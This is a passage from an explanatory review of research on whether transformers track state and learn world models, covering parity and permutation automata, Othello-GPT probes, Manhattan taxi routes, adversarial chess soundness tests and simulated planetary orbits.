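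They also trained networks that never saw the full state. In one test the labels showed only whether the walker was at a wall, and in another they gave the new position of just one of five permuted objects. This resembles next-token prediction, where the next symbol depends on the state but doesn't reveal all of it. The best runs still reached 99.6% to 100% accuracy on strings of 40 symbols. Hiding the labels at random positions lowered accuracy more. On permutations of five objects, the accuracy of transformers dropped considerably as the labels became sparser, while an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, was unaffected.

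### Why unseen counts cause errors

The parity networks that failed on unfamiliar inputs had trained on strings of 40 fair bits. If these networks were counting ones, they had to learn the parity of each count from training strings with that count. Liu and colleagues tested them on strings in which each bit was a 1 with probability between 0.05 and 0.95. At 0.95, a typical string has 38 ones. Among 5 million fair strings, the expected number with 38 or more ones is about 0.004, so the networks would almost certainly never have seen that count in training.

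Longer strings have the same problem. The number of 1s in 100 fair bits has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The chance of 75 or more is about 2.8 in 10 million, so a million training strings would contain about 0.3 such strings on average. A network may have no examples from which to learn the parity of 75.

A recurrent network has much less to learn. The parity automaton has two states and two symbols, so it has four transitions, and every training string contains each of them many times. A string with 38 ones uses the same four transitions. This explains why the LSTM kept perfect accuracy at every probability.

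The transformers did worse on low totals than on high ones, even though low totals are common. In training, a low total nearly always comes early in the string. Having two 1s after four symbols is ordinary, but the probability of having two after 40 symbols is below one in a billion. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks had linked totals to positions. In support of this, training with randomly shifted position numbers considerably improved accuracy on low totals.

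The counting construction has none of these faults on inputs of the length it was built for. Its feed-forward network stores the right answer for every total from 0 to T, so it is correct on all 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, including the string of 100 ones. The pairwise construction is also exact on every input of its length. The brittle networks are those that have only partly learned a shortcut, with some entries missing or wrong. Elsewhere in machine learning, "shortcut" usually means a misleading cue that a network picked up from its training data. Liu and colleagues connect the two senses, noting that a partly learned computational shortcut can also be a shortcut of this other kind.

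Some shortcuts should also be more brittle than others. For parity, the pairwise method composes only two maps, "keep the state" and "switch it", and all four combinations are common at every layer. A network that had learned this method would not need a table of totals, which training can leave incomplete. Liu and colleagues mention their pairwise construction as a possible route to shortcuts that survive a change in the input distribution, but leave this to future work.

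### Longer strings, and the repair

A shortcut that works for strings of one length is not guaranteed to work for longer ones. The counting network has no entry for totals above T, and the pairwise network has too few layers for longer strings. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 8 to 128. Accuracy dropped sharply on both parity and a language of matched brackets nested at most four deep.

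Some of the loss came from position numbers that were absent from training. Shifting the numbers by a random amount during training, so that they covered the test range, improved accuracy on longer strings but didn't make it perfect. Leaving out position numbers also helped.

The repair that worked fully was to make the network write down each state as it went. Instead of reading only the symbols, the network reads each symbol followed by the state after it:

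first symbol, first state, second symbol, second state, and so on.

During training, the network receives the automaton's true states as input. At test time, it receives its own earlier predictions instead. It needs only the latest state and the latest symbol to find the next state, so its task reduces to applying the automaton's transition rule.

Writing out the states made no difference by itself, because the network could ignore them and still compute each answer from the whole string. Liu and colleagues therefore also biased the attention towards recent positions. With both changes, the transformers kept perfect accuracy under shifted probabilities and on longer strings, as the LSTM did. This is slower, because the network has to run once for each symbol instead of once for the whole string.

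So the same kind of network can learn either method from the same automaton. Which one it learns depends on what the task requires it to output and which positions its attention weights most heavily.

### Two algorithms for tracking permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked more closely at which shortcut a transformer learns. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, some pretrained on text and others randomly initialized, to read a sequence of 100 permutations of three or five objects and output the arrangement after each one. The five-object task is demanding because every problem in NC¹ reduces to tracking permutations of five objects.

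The researchers listed four ways a transformer might do this. It could step through the permutations, compute everything in a fixed number of layers, or combine neighbouring stretches as in the pairwise method, which they call the associative algorithm. The fourth, which they call the parity-associative algorithm, first finds whether the final arrangement is even or odd. Every permutation is even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes to produce it, and the final arrangement is odd exactly when the sequence contains an odd number of odd permutations. A network can work this out by counting in a few early layers, which rules out half of the possible arrangements. A pairwise procedure then finds the right one among the rest.

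Li and colleagues used two kinds of test to tell these apart. In the first, they ran a model on a sequence with its first permutation altered, then replaced the activations at the early positions of some layer with those from the original sequence. If the original answer returned, the model was still using those positions at that layer. With each layer, a model that steps through the input would stop depending on one more position, while a pairwise model should stop depending on stretches that double in length. They found the doubling pattern. In the second test, they used linear probes to read the arrangement at each position. The share of positions where the probes succeeded also grew roughly exponentially with depth.

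The models fell into two groups. In the first, the results matched the associative algorithm, and probes could detect parity (whether a permutation is even or odd) only in the last layer or not at all. In the second, probes could detect parity from intermediate layers, and some early attention heads focused on the odd permutations. Li and colleagues found no evidence that the models stepped through the states one at a time. They also found no evidence of a solution that uses a fixed number of layers, even for three objects, where such a solution exists.

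Two models trained on the same task could learn different algorithms even if only the order of their training data differed. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm if they had already trained on text, and towards the parity-associative one if they hadn't. Model size made little difference. Training on another task first could steer the outcome. Models that first learned to predict only parity (even or odd) went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm. Models that started from random parameters and first trained to predict the next symbol in artificial documents with "topics" always learned the associative one.

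Both groups were accurate on new sequences of familiar length but failed abruptly at some length close to or beyond that of the training sequences. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. In the parity-associative models, the even-or-odd property stayed correct on longer sequences than the full arrangement did, so the second stage failed first. These models also represented the second stage differently between runs, and Li and colleagues suspect that it relies on fragile rules or memorised cases.

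Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tests have limits. A model that uses an algorithm must show its pattern, but a model that shows the pattern may be doing something more complicated. The results are stronger evidence against stepping than for the models following either algorithm exactly. They also don't establish that language models use the same methods to track the situations described in ordinary text.

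It is still unclear why training produces one method rather than another. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) poses the open question of when gradient-based training leads transformers to the constant-depth algebraic shortcuts rather than sequential or pairwise composition.

### What happens as inputs outgrow the depth

If a transformer composes stretches of input layer by layer, the length it can handle should depend on its depth. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ceiling of a Task* with small transformers trained on the even permutations of five objects, again with the correct result after every position. Accuracy collapsed at 16 permutations with two layers and at 64 with four layers, but was still 88.6% at 64 with eight layers.

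They also measured how far into the input each network kept the running result correct. Two layers got through about 8 permutations, four layers about 30 and eight layers about 110. Composing strictly in pairs would cover 4, 16 and 256 permutations at those depths. The shallower networks must therefore have combined more than two stretches per layer. The eight-layer networks fell short of 256, though the longest inputs had only 128 permutations.

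The theorem by Liu and colleagues on non-solvable automata shows only that a network of fixed depth must go wrong on some long input. Under a slightly stronger version of the theorem's assumption about circuits, He and colleagues show that a network of fixed depth and polynomial size does hardly better than guessing among the 60 possible results on sufficiently long random sequences. If this assumption is right, the errors aren't confined to rare inputs, and even the loss on typical data would eventually reveal the failure.

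Training can also miss a shortcut that exists. He and colleagues trained networks on a solvable automaton with 60 states, built from the even permutations of four objects and a counter modulo 5. Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees a constant-depth solution, but on sequences of 128 symbols the networks got a quarter of the answers right. He and colleagues' explanation accounts for this figure exactly. The part of the result that doesn't depend on order has 15 possible values, so a network that finds it by counting has to guess among the four remaining states.

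When the networks wrote down the running result after every permutation, they were correct at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced this record with filler, accuracy fell to about 1/60. Networks trained to write down only every second result, or fewer, did no better than guessing. In principle, writing down every second result should be enough, because a four-layer network can compose two permutations in one pass. This failure therefore probably comes from training rather than from a lack of depth.

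Large language models have the same difficulty when the problem is stated in words. He and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models an object's starting orientation, a list of rotations and a table of their effects, and asked which of 60 orientations the object ended in. When it could write out its reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model was right 62% of the time for four rotations and 29% for eight. When the models could not write out their reasoning, none exceeded 3% for any number of rotations tested.

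*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) covers easier kinds of tracking as well. It sorts problems into four levels, which correspond to operations on the variables of a computer program:

- setting a variable once and never changing it
- overwriting a variable with a new value
- updating a variable from its own value, as in x = x + 5
- copying or swapping values between variables

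The first three levels are all solvable, and the last includes the permutations of five objects. One theorem in the paper concerns an idealised transformer that averages over the positions it attends to and whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. Assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a single network of this kind can handle a finite state-tracking problem at every length exactly when the problem is solvable. This goes beyond the result of Liu and colleagues, which allows a different network for each length.

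Trained transformers fell well short of this. They failed on sequences longer than those in training, even for variables that never change, and on the fourth level they didn't learn the task even at the training length. Models with recurrent components generalized fully to longer sequences on the first three levels and to a limited degree on the fourth. *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (2026) reports an earlier comparison's finding that transformers need much more training data than recurrent networks as the number of states and the sequence length grow, and that what they learn at one length helps little or even hurts at another.

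The benchmark also includes commercial models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families. They did well on the first two levels, but their accuracy on the third and fourth fell as the sequences grew longer and was close to zero on the hardest problems.

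## Street maps, Othello and chess: testing models against known rules

Unlike the transformers in Liu and colleagues' main experiments, a language model is normally trained only on sequences of tokens, not on states, so it can learn about the states only from what comes next. To find out how much a model recovers this way, researchers train it on sequences from a world whose rules they know completely, such as a street map or a board game, and compare its predictions and internal activations with those rules.

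### Nearly valid predictions

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a world as a finite automaton. In each state, some tokens are valid and lead to another state, and the rest are invalid. By the paper's definition, a model recovers the automaton if it can generate every valid sequence and no invalid one.

They prove that a model recovers the rules exactly when, after every valid sequence, it gives positive probability to all the valid next tokens and to no others. The proof is short, because a sequence is valid only if each of its tokens is valid where it appears.

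A model can predict valid moves almost every time without recovering any of a game's structure. Vafa and colleagues give the example of cumulative Connect-4, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is invalid only if its column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a valid move in more than 99% of states.

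The guesser's log loss is also close to the minimum. If the players choose at random among the open columns, the first column typically fills up about 96% of the way through the game, and until then 1/7 is exactly the right probability for each column. Over the whole game, the guesser's loss is only about 0.03 bits per move above the entropy.

### Comparing what can follow

A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s suggests a better test. It implies that for any two different states of a minimal automaton (one without redundant states), some continuation is valid from one state and invalid from the other. That continuation may be many tokens long, and a test that checks only the next token would then miss it.

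In a version of the game with two columns, L and R, and three rows, the moves LR leave two free spaces in each column, while LL leaves one in the left column and three in the right. Both boards have the same valid next tokens, L and R. But only the first board has room for two more discs in the left column, so the continuations LL, LRL and RLL are valid there but not on the second. RRR is valid only on the second board.

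Vafa and colleagues define the Myhill–Nerode interior of two states as the set of continuations that are valid from both. The boundary is the set of continuations that are valid from one state but become invalid from the other at their last token. For one pair of boards in the seven-column game, the shortest continuation on the boundary has four moves, while the interior contains about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves.

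They derive two tests from this:

- **Compression.** Two histories that lead to the same state, such as LR and RL, should allow the same continuations. A pair scores 1 if the model treats them alike, and 0 if it allows any continuation after one but not the other.
- **Distinction.** Two histories that lead to different states, such as LR and LL, should allow different continuations. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model gets right, by allowing the continuation after the first history and rejecting it after the second. Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that the automaton confirms.

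The uniform guesser passes the compression test because it treats all histories alike, but its distinction recall is zero. A model that stored every history separately could have high distinction recall but fail the compression test.

A neural network gives every token some probability, so the tests use a probability threshold of 0.01 to decide which tokens count as allowed. Boundaries are usually too large to list, so for each pair the tests approximate the model's boundary by sampling 30 continuations from it.

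### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to routes through Manhattan, starting from New York taxi records. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consists of an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker, and the map itself is not part of the training data. Each state is a pair of current intersection and destination, so the automaton has about 21 million states.

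The records contain only pickup and drop-off points, so the researchers filled in the routes. One training set used the shortest path. A second used the shortest paths under 50 different sets of random street delays, which imitated traffic. The third used random walks of up to 100 steps instead of the records. On origin-destination pairs absent from training, the models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The model trained on the first set found the true shortest path for 97% of the pairs.

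| | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequences | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Model parameters | 89.3 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Top predicted turn is valid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe finds the intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
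| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

All three models recovered the map by the usual measures, though none was perfect (the scores of 1.00 for valid turns are rounded). The compression test, which checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes to the same place, gave a different result. Even the model trained on random walks failed it for half of the states, although a probe could read the right intersection from its activations 99% of the time. This model scored 100% when the test compared only the next turn, so its failures appeared only over longer continuations.

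The low distinction recall of the other two models is harder to interpret. Legal but roundabout turns almost never occur in their training data, so a perfect predictor of that data would give such turns almost no probability. It would then reject many continuations that the map allows and fail the test. The data came from a map combined with a route planner, but the test checks only the map. The researchers also built the test histories from random walks, which these two models had not seen in training.

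Neither point accounts for the random-walk model's compression failures. In its data, what comes next depends only on the current intersection, the destination and the number of steps so far. The two histories in each compression pair share all three, so a perfect predictor would give identical probabilities after both.

To see what the errors looked like, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from each model's routes between 6,400 origin-destination pairs. Their algorithm kept the intersections in their true places and drew the real streets wherever a route was valid. Where a route took an impossible turn, it added a false street to a nearby intersection, choosing the one that made the most later turns valid. The resulting maps contained streets that ran east but were labeled "northwest", and streets that would have to pass over others on flyovers.

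A model that had the right map but occasionally wrote a wrong direction might also produce false streets. As a control, the researchers took valid routes and randomly changed a direction in the same share of them as the model had got wrong (20% for the random-walk model). The map from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real one than the model's map was, so the model's mistakes are not just random slips.

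### Detours

Vafa and colleagues then tested the models with detours. At each step, with some probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a valid way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were valid.

| Chance of a detour at each step | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
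| 1% | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

A driver with a map could plan a new route from wherever the detour ended. The models trained on shortest paths mostly failed to do this, because a history with a detour is usually not the start of any shortest path. Such histories hardly ever occur in training, so they barely affect the loss. The detour test requires only one valid route, whereas the distinction test requires the model to consider every legal turn. Failing the detour test is therefore stronger evidence that these two models lack a usable map.

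The random-walk model kept its accuracy until half the turns were detours, despite its compression score of 0.50. It was trained on trips that wandered in every direction, and perhaps an imperfect map was enough to handle detours. It also had by far the most training data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the routes' variety from the effect of their number.

### Seating puzzles

The same framework applies to large language models if researchers can find a suitable automaton. Vafa and colleagues used a puzzle with three people and three seats, in which each statement ("Person A is sitting in seat 1") narrows down the possible arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements still possible, and a statement is valid if it fits at least one of them. They tested eight models available in 2024. When the statements fully determined the seating, accuracy ranged from 77% for Llama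 2 to 100% for GPT-4. Compression precision ranged from 0.08 to 0.53 (0.21 for GPT-4), and distinction recall ranged from 0.18 to 0.57 (0.56 for GPT-4).

The researchers conclude that a model can solve the puzzle without a coherent world model. But the compression score exaggerates the gap between the two, because a model fails a state if it gives inconsistent answers on any one of five sampled statements. Suppose a model judged each statement correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors. Its answers would be consistent on a single statement 74.5% of the time and on all five only 23% of the time. GPT-4's compression score of 0.21 is therefore compatible with a model that usually gets the state right but makes frequent mistakes. However, such a model would have a distinction recall of 0.72, and GPT-4's was lower.

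### A board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is the most closely studied test of this kind, and researchers disagree about what the results mean. Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The contents of a square therefore depend on many earlier moves, and a list of moves doesn't include them.

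In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained eight-layer transformers, which they called Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. They trained one version on about 110,000 championship games and the other on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time for the first version and 0.01% for the second, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a model trained without any of the games that began with one particular opening still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on the full range of games.

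Linear probes trained to read each square's contents (black, white or empty) from the models' activations got more than 20% of squares wrong. Small two-layer neural network probes got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer of the model trained on random games, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so Li and colleagues also tested whether the model uses it. They changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then checked whether the predicted moves were the legal ones on the altered board. In a test of 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if they had not changed. The edit worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

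The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) noticed that the model plays both sides in turn, so they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to flip a disc in the model's representation of the board, with an average of 0.10 errors per position.

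The model has a variable from which anyone can compute the colours, but people describe the board with a different one. This is the difference between state recovery and latent recovery. The experiment also illustrates how a probe for the wrong variable can miss a state that the network represents.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the model's internal board doesn't fully explain its predictions. From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. They suggest that it uses simpler rules late in the game, when most squares are full and a large share of the empty ones are legal moves. Editing the internal board in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, so the model appears to use both the board and the simpler rules.

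### A bag of heuristics

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 LessWrong report by researchers in a training programme led by Nanda, accepts that the model represents the board internally and examines how it computes that representation. The researchers' best guess is that the model adds up many local rules of thumb, none of which is always right.

One such rule in the first two layers is that if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule gives the wrong result when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers correct it. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number and may help the model rule out corner squares early in the game, when no legal move can reach them.

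The second half of the computation, from board to legal moves, looked similar. Othello has 1,036 local patterns that make a move legal, each a line of opposing discs that ends in one of the player's own. The model had 610 neurons that each detected a group of these patterns for a single square almost perfectly. Neurons in three of the layers covered about 75% of all patterns. Turning off pattern neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding moves by an average of 1.5 percentage points. Turning them off in the last layer raised it by 15 points, so the neurons there seem to reduce these probabilities.

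The researchers add that they can't rule out a compact algorithm that operates alongside the heuristics. Readers of the post objected that any fast parallel computation might look like a collection of heuristics. A standard circuit that adds two numbers in a fixed number of steps also consists of many small logical checks, none of which shows the algorithm on its own. Replaying an Othello game move by move takes up to 60 steps, but the model has only eight layers. It also can't use a finished board from an earlier move to compute the current one, because both boards are ready at the same layer.

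These points match the automata results in the previous section. Finding a bag of local rules in Othello-GPT is a reason to doubt that it performs the same computation as the game, but it isn't evidence against the model recovering the board state. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear board probe works even on a one-layer Othello-GPT, which can't replay the game.

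Later papers still describe Othello-GPT as a success. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a compelling example of a model that updates an internal picture of a changing world, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) argues that models trained on Othello games learn the rules rather than just memorise patterns. Whether such models have a world model depends on whether the term requires one rule for how states change, or only a correct state that the model uses.

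### Two Othello models, two results

Vafa and colleagues took the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained and tested them on pairs of openings that lead to the same board.

| | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Valid games, no detours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
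| Valid games, 1% detours | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Valid games, 10% detours | 0.05 | 0.97 |

The model trained on random games passed the tests almost perfectly, so a transformer can pass them. The model trained on championship games failed nearly every compression test and broke down after a few unexpected moves.

Vafa and colleagues write that the two models performed similarly on earlier measures. Li and colleagues had already reported a difference, with 5.17% illegal predictions for the championship model and 0.01% for the other, but those figures didn't show how little of the game's structure the championship model had. Expert players avoid most legal moves, so training on their games does little to teach a model the difference between an illegal move and a bad one. The championship set was also about 180 times smaller, and this comparison doesn't show whether its size or the kind of games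 in it mattered more.

### An opponent that looks for illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity compared chess datasets of different kinds and sizes. They tested only for soundness (no invalid continuations), which can take far less memory than full recovery of the rules. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) proves that, for a family of finite automata, a learner can generate without errors using modest memory but needs exponential memory to identify the automaton exactly.

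Their test is a game in which an adversary plays White by legal moves only, and the model plays Black by always choosing its most probable move. The adversary wins if the model ever chooses an illegal move or wrongly announces the end of the game. The strongest adversary looks one move ahead. For each legal move a that it could play after the game so far, s, it finds the illegal reply b to which the model would give the highest probability. It then plays the move that makes this probability largest:

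a* = argmax over legal a of ( max over illegal b of M(b | s, a) ).

The researchers trained 24 GPT-2 models of 86 million parameters, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training objectives. Three sets contained random games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by the chess program Stockfish, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. On ordinary unseen games, the models trained on the largest sets of each kind chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

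None of the 24 models was sound. The strongest adversary won 97.2% to 100% of 1,000 games against each of the 12 models trained on random games. Each game started from a different ten-move opening in the training data. One of these models, trained to predict the next token in 10 million random games, chose legal moves 99.86% of the time on unseen games. At that rate, it would make an illegal move in about 7% of games if it made 50 moves in each. A random opponent beat this model in 67% of games. The strongest adversary beat it in 97%, and about half of those wins came from inducing the model to announce the end of the game too early.

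### Random games against good games

More training data made the models sounder for every kind of game and every objective. With ordinary next-token training, the model trained on 16 million Lichess games lost to the strongest adversary in about 38% of games, much less often than any model trained on random games. This seems to contradict the Othello and taxi results, in which random data worked better.

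Vafa and colleagues require the model to allow every legal continuation. A model that imitates good players fails this test because it gives legal but bad moves too little probability. Balogh and Jelasity check only whether the model's first choice is legal. A model that imitates good players concentrates its probability on a few sensible moves, so its first choice is seldom illegal.

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess model was sound only near familiar positions, so they started further games with random legal moves that were absent from training. The adversary won 67% of games after 20 such moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. This test is similar to the taxi detours. Varied training data seem to protect a model better in unfamiliar positions, but the experiments don't establish how varied the data must be, and only theorems could give a guarantee.

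The second objective replaced the actual next token with an equal probability for every legal one, so the researchers had to know the rules during training. Models trained this way lasted longer. Against the strongest adversary, the version trained on 10 million random games lasted 81 moves on average, compared with 51 for ordinary training. It still lost nearly every time, in part because the models became very unreliable after 150 moves, the maximum length of a training game. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the models don't use an abstract board that is independent of game length. Some of this failure could instead come from position numbers that were absent from training, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

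### Boards that the chess models don't use

The other two objectives added a linear probe to the model and trained both together, so that the model learned to predict both the board state and the next token. The probes became almost perfect on the large datasets, but the models' soundness hardly changed.

Balogh and Jelasity then looked for a link between the probe's board and the model's predictions. An adversary that chose moves to confuse the probe did make it less accurate, but was much weaker at provoking illegal moves than the one that looked for them directly. On the large datasets, between 2% and 19% of the illegal moves it provoked were legal on the probe's board. The model chose the rest even though they were illegal on that board too. They also measured how the final activations would have to change to improve the probe and the move prediction. The two directions were almost perpendicular,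 so the tasks appear to depend on separate parts of the representation. They conclude that the board a probe extracts has no causal role in the predictions of most of these models.

In Othello, by contrast, editing the model's internal board changed its moves. The results may differ partly because the researchers studied different layers. Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, where a model could already have turned the board into move probabilities and no longer need it. Li and colleagues got their best results by editing every layer from the middle of the network onwards. The chess results therefore don't rule out that the model uses a board represented in its middle layers. They do show that an accurate probe, even one trained jointly with the model, is no evidence that the model uses the decoded board to choose its moves.

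### Thresholds, worst cases and small models

Balogh and Jelasity object that the tests by Vafa and colleagues depend on an arbitrary probability threshold. The objection has some force for the taxi model trained on random walks. Vafa and colleagues repeated their tests with other thresholds:

| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
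| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The second row differs slightly from the main result because of sampling. Vafa and colleagues reply that no threshold gives a coherent map. At 0.0001, though, the model comes fairly close, and the test is strict, since a pair fails if even one token falls below the threshold in any of 30 sampled routes. For the two models trained on shortest paths, distinction recall was no higher than 0.34 at any threshold. Vafa and colleagues also tried using a token's rank or the cumulative probability of the top tokens to decide whether it counted as allowed, and again no model passed.

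The chess test needs no threshold because it checks only the move the model chooses. The result could still be specific to models that always take their top choice, so Balogh and Jelasity repeated the test with models that sampled from their four most probable tokens. The strongest adversary beat the models trained on random games in 96% to 100% of games.

The models also failed without an adversary, which helps answer the objection that a worst-case search is unfair because one illegal move in a contrived game doesn't show how much of the rules a model lacks. When Balogh and Jelasity let the models play both sides from the same openings, the next-token model trained on 10 million random games broke a rule in 26% of games, and the Lichess model in 43%. Compared with the other opponents' wins, a larger share of the strongest adversary's wins came from rule violations, such as moving a piece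 that couldn't legally move, rather than from the model losing track of where the pieces stood. This suggests that the models lack some knowledge of how pieces may move, a gap that would barely affect a measure of average legality.

Worst-case failures matter most to someone who wants to rely on the model in new situations or infer the rules from it. If the model only has to produce moves in ordinary games, the 99.86% may reasonably matter more.

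The chess models were also small by current standards, each taking at most 37 hours to train on one graphics processor. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 more of the same size with the LLaMA architecture, and none were sound either. Since soundness improved steadily with data, larger models trained on more games might do much better. The taxi models had up to 1.5 billion parameters, but nobody in these studies ran the adversarial games or the map tests on a frontier language model.

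Extra size might not help, however. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* raises the concern that Othello-GPT, with 25 million parameters, is much too large for its task and has room to store thousands of local rules. The paper suggests that a smaller network might have to learn a more general algorithm.

The tests also need known rules, and the versions by Vafa and colleagues need rules that can be written as a finite automaton. For worlds that don't fit this form, such as planets in motion, researchers have instead fine-tuned the trained model on a related task to see what it carries over.

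## Planetary orbits and arithmetic: accurate prediction from piecemeal rules

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, and his rules predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton's later laws of motion and gravity yield the same ellipses, but they also give the force on each planet and apply to much more than orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained only to predict planetary positions learns Newton's laws. A planet's position varies continuously, so the tests for finite automata that Vafa's earlier study used on street maps don't apply.

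### The inductive bias probe

The new test examines how a trained model generalises from a few examples of a new task. Many functions fit any small set of examples, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of them rather than others. A world model allows only functions of the form y = g(φ(x)), where φ(x) is the state that input x leads to, so two inputs that lead to the same state must have the same output. A model that has learned the state should tend to learn functions of this form.

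The simplest version is for worlds with finitely many states and tasks with outputs 0 and 1:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Pick 100 inputs, label each one according to its state, and fine-tune a copy of the model (train it further) on them.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. If fine-tuning includes the first sequence with label 1, a model that generalises by position will also predict 1 for the second.

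Two scores summarise the predictions. With m_D for the model after fine-tuning on dataset D, they are

R-IB = the probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − the probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

R-IB measures whether the model makes the same predictions for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether its predictions differ for inputs with different states. Two different states get the same random label half the time, so even a perfect learner's predictions agree on half of such pairs. The researchers therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that always predicts the label 0 has an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.

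For continuous states, the researchers measure how similar the model's predictions for two inputs are across all the small datasets. They compare this with an oracle, a simple learner fitted to the same datasets with the true state as its input. Whenever the oracle makes similar predictions for two inputs, the model should too.

### Simulated solar systems

Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with one star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and up to ten planets. The simulation ignored the planets' weak pull on one another. Each sequence lists the positions of the bodies at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 times as wide as the distance from the earth to the sun, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next bin.

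The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times lower than that of a baseline that repeats the last position. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times lower.

The probe defined the state as six numbers: the two masses, the relative position and the relative velocity. The outputs in each small dataset were a random linear function of these numbers. The fine-tuned models often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones, so they matched the oracle poorly.

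The researchers then tested how well the transformer predicted gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as F = G m₁m₂/r² for a planet of mass m₁ at distance r from a star of mass m₂. They fine-tuned it on the orbits of our solar system with 1% of the true force vectors, and it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 others. They supplied two known forces for each test system, because the masses stay constant along an orbit and only r changes.

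Finally, they applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of 1,000 predictions each. They call each sample a galaxy.

| Sample | Formula recovered (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
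| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The procedure found Newton's law in all five samples when given predictions from an oracle that averaged the two most similar training states, so it can find the law when the predictions follow it.

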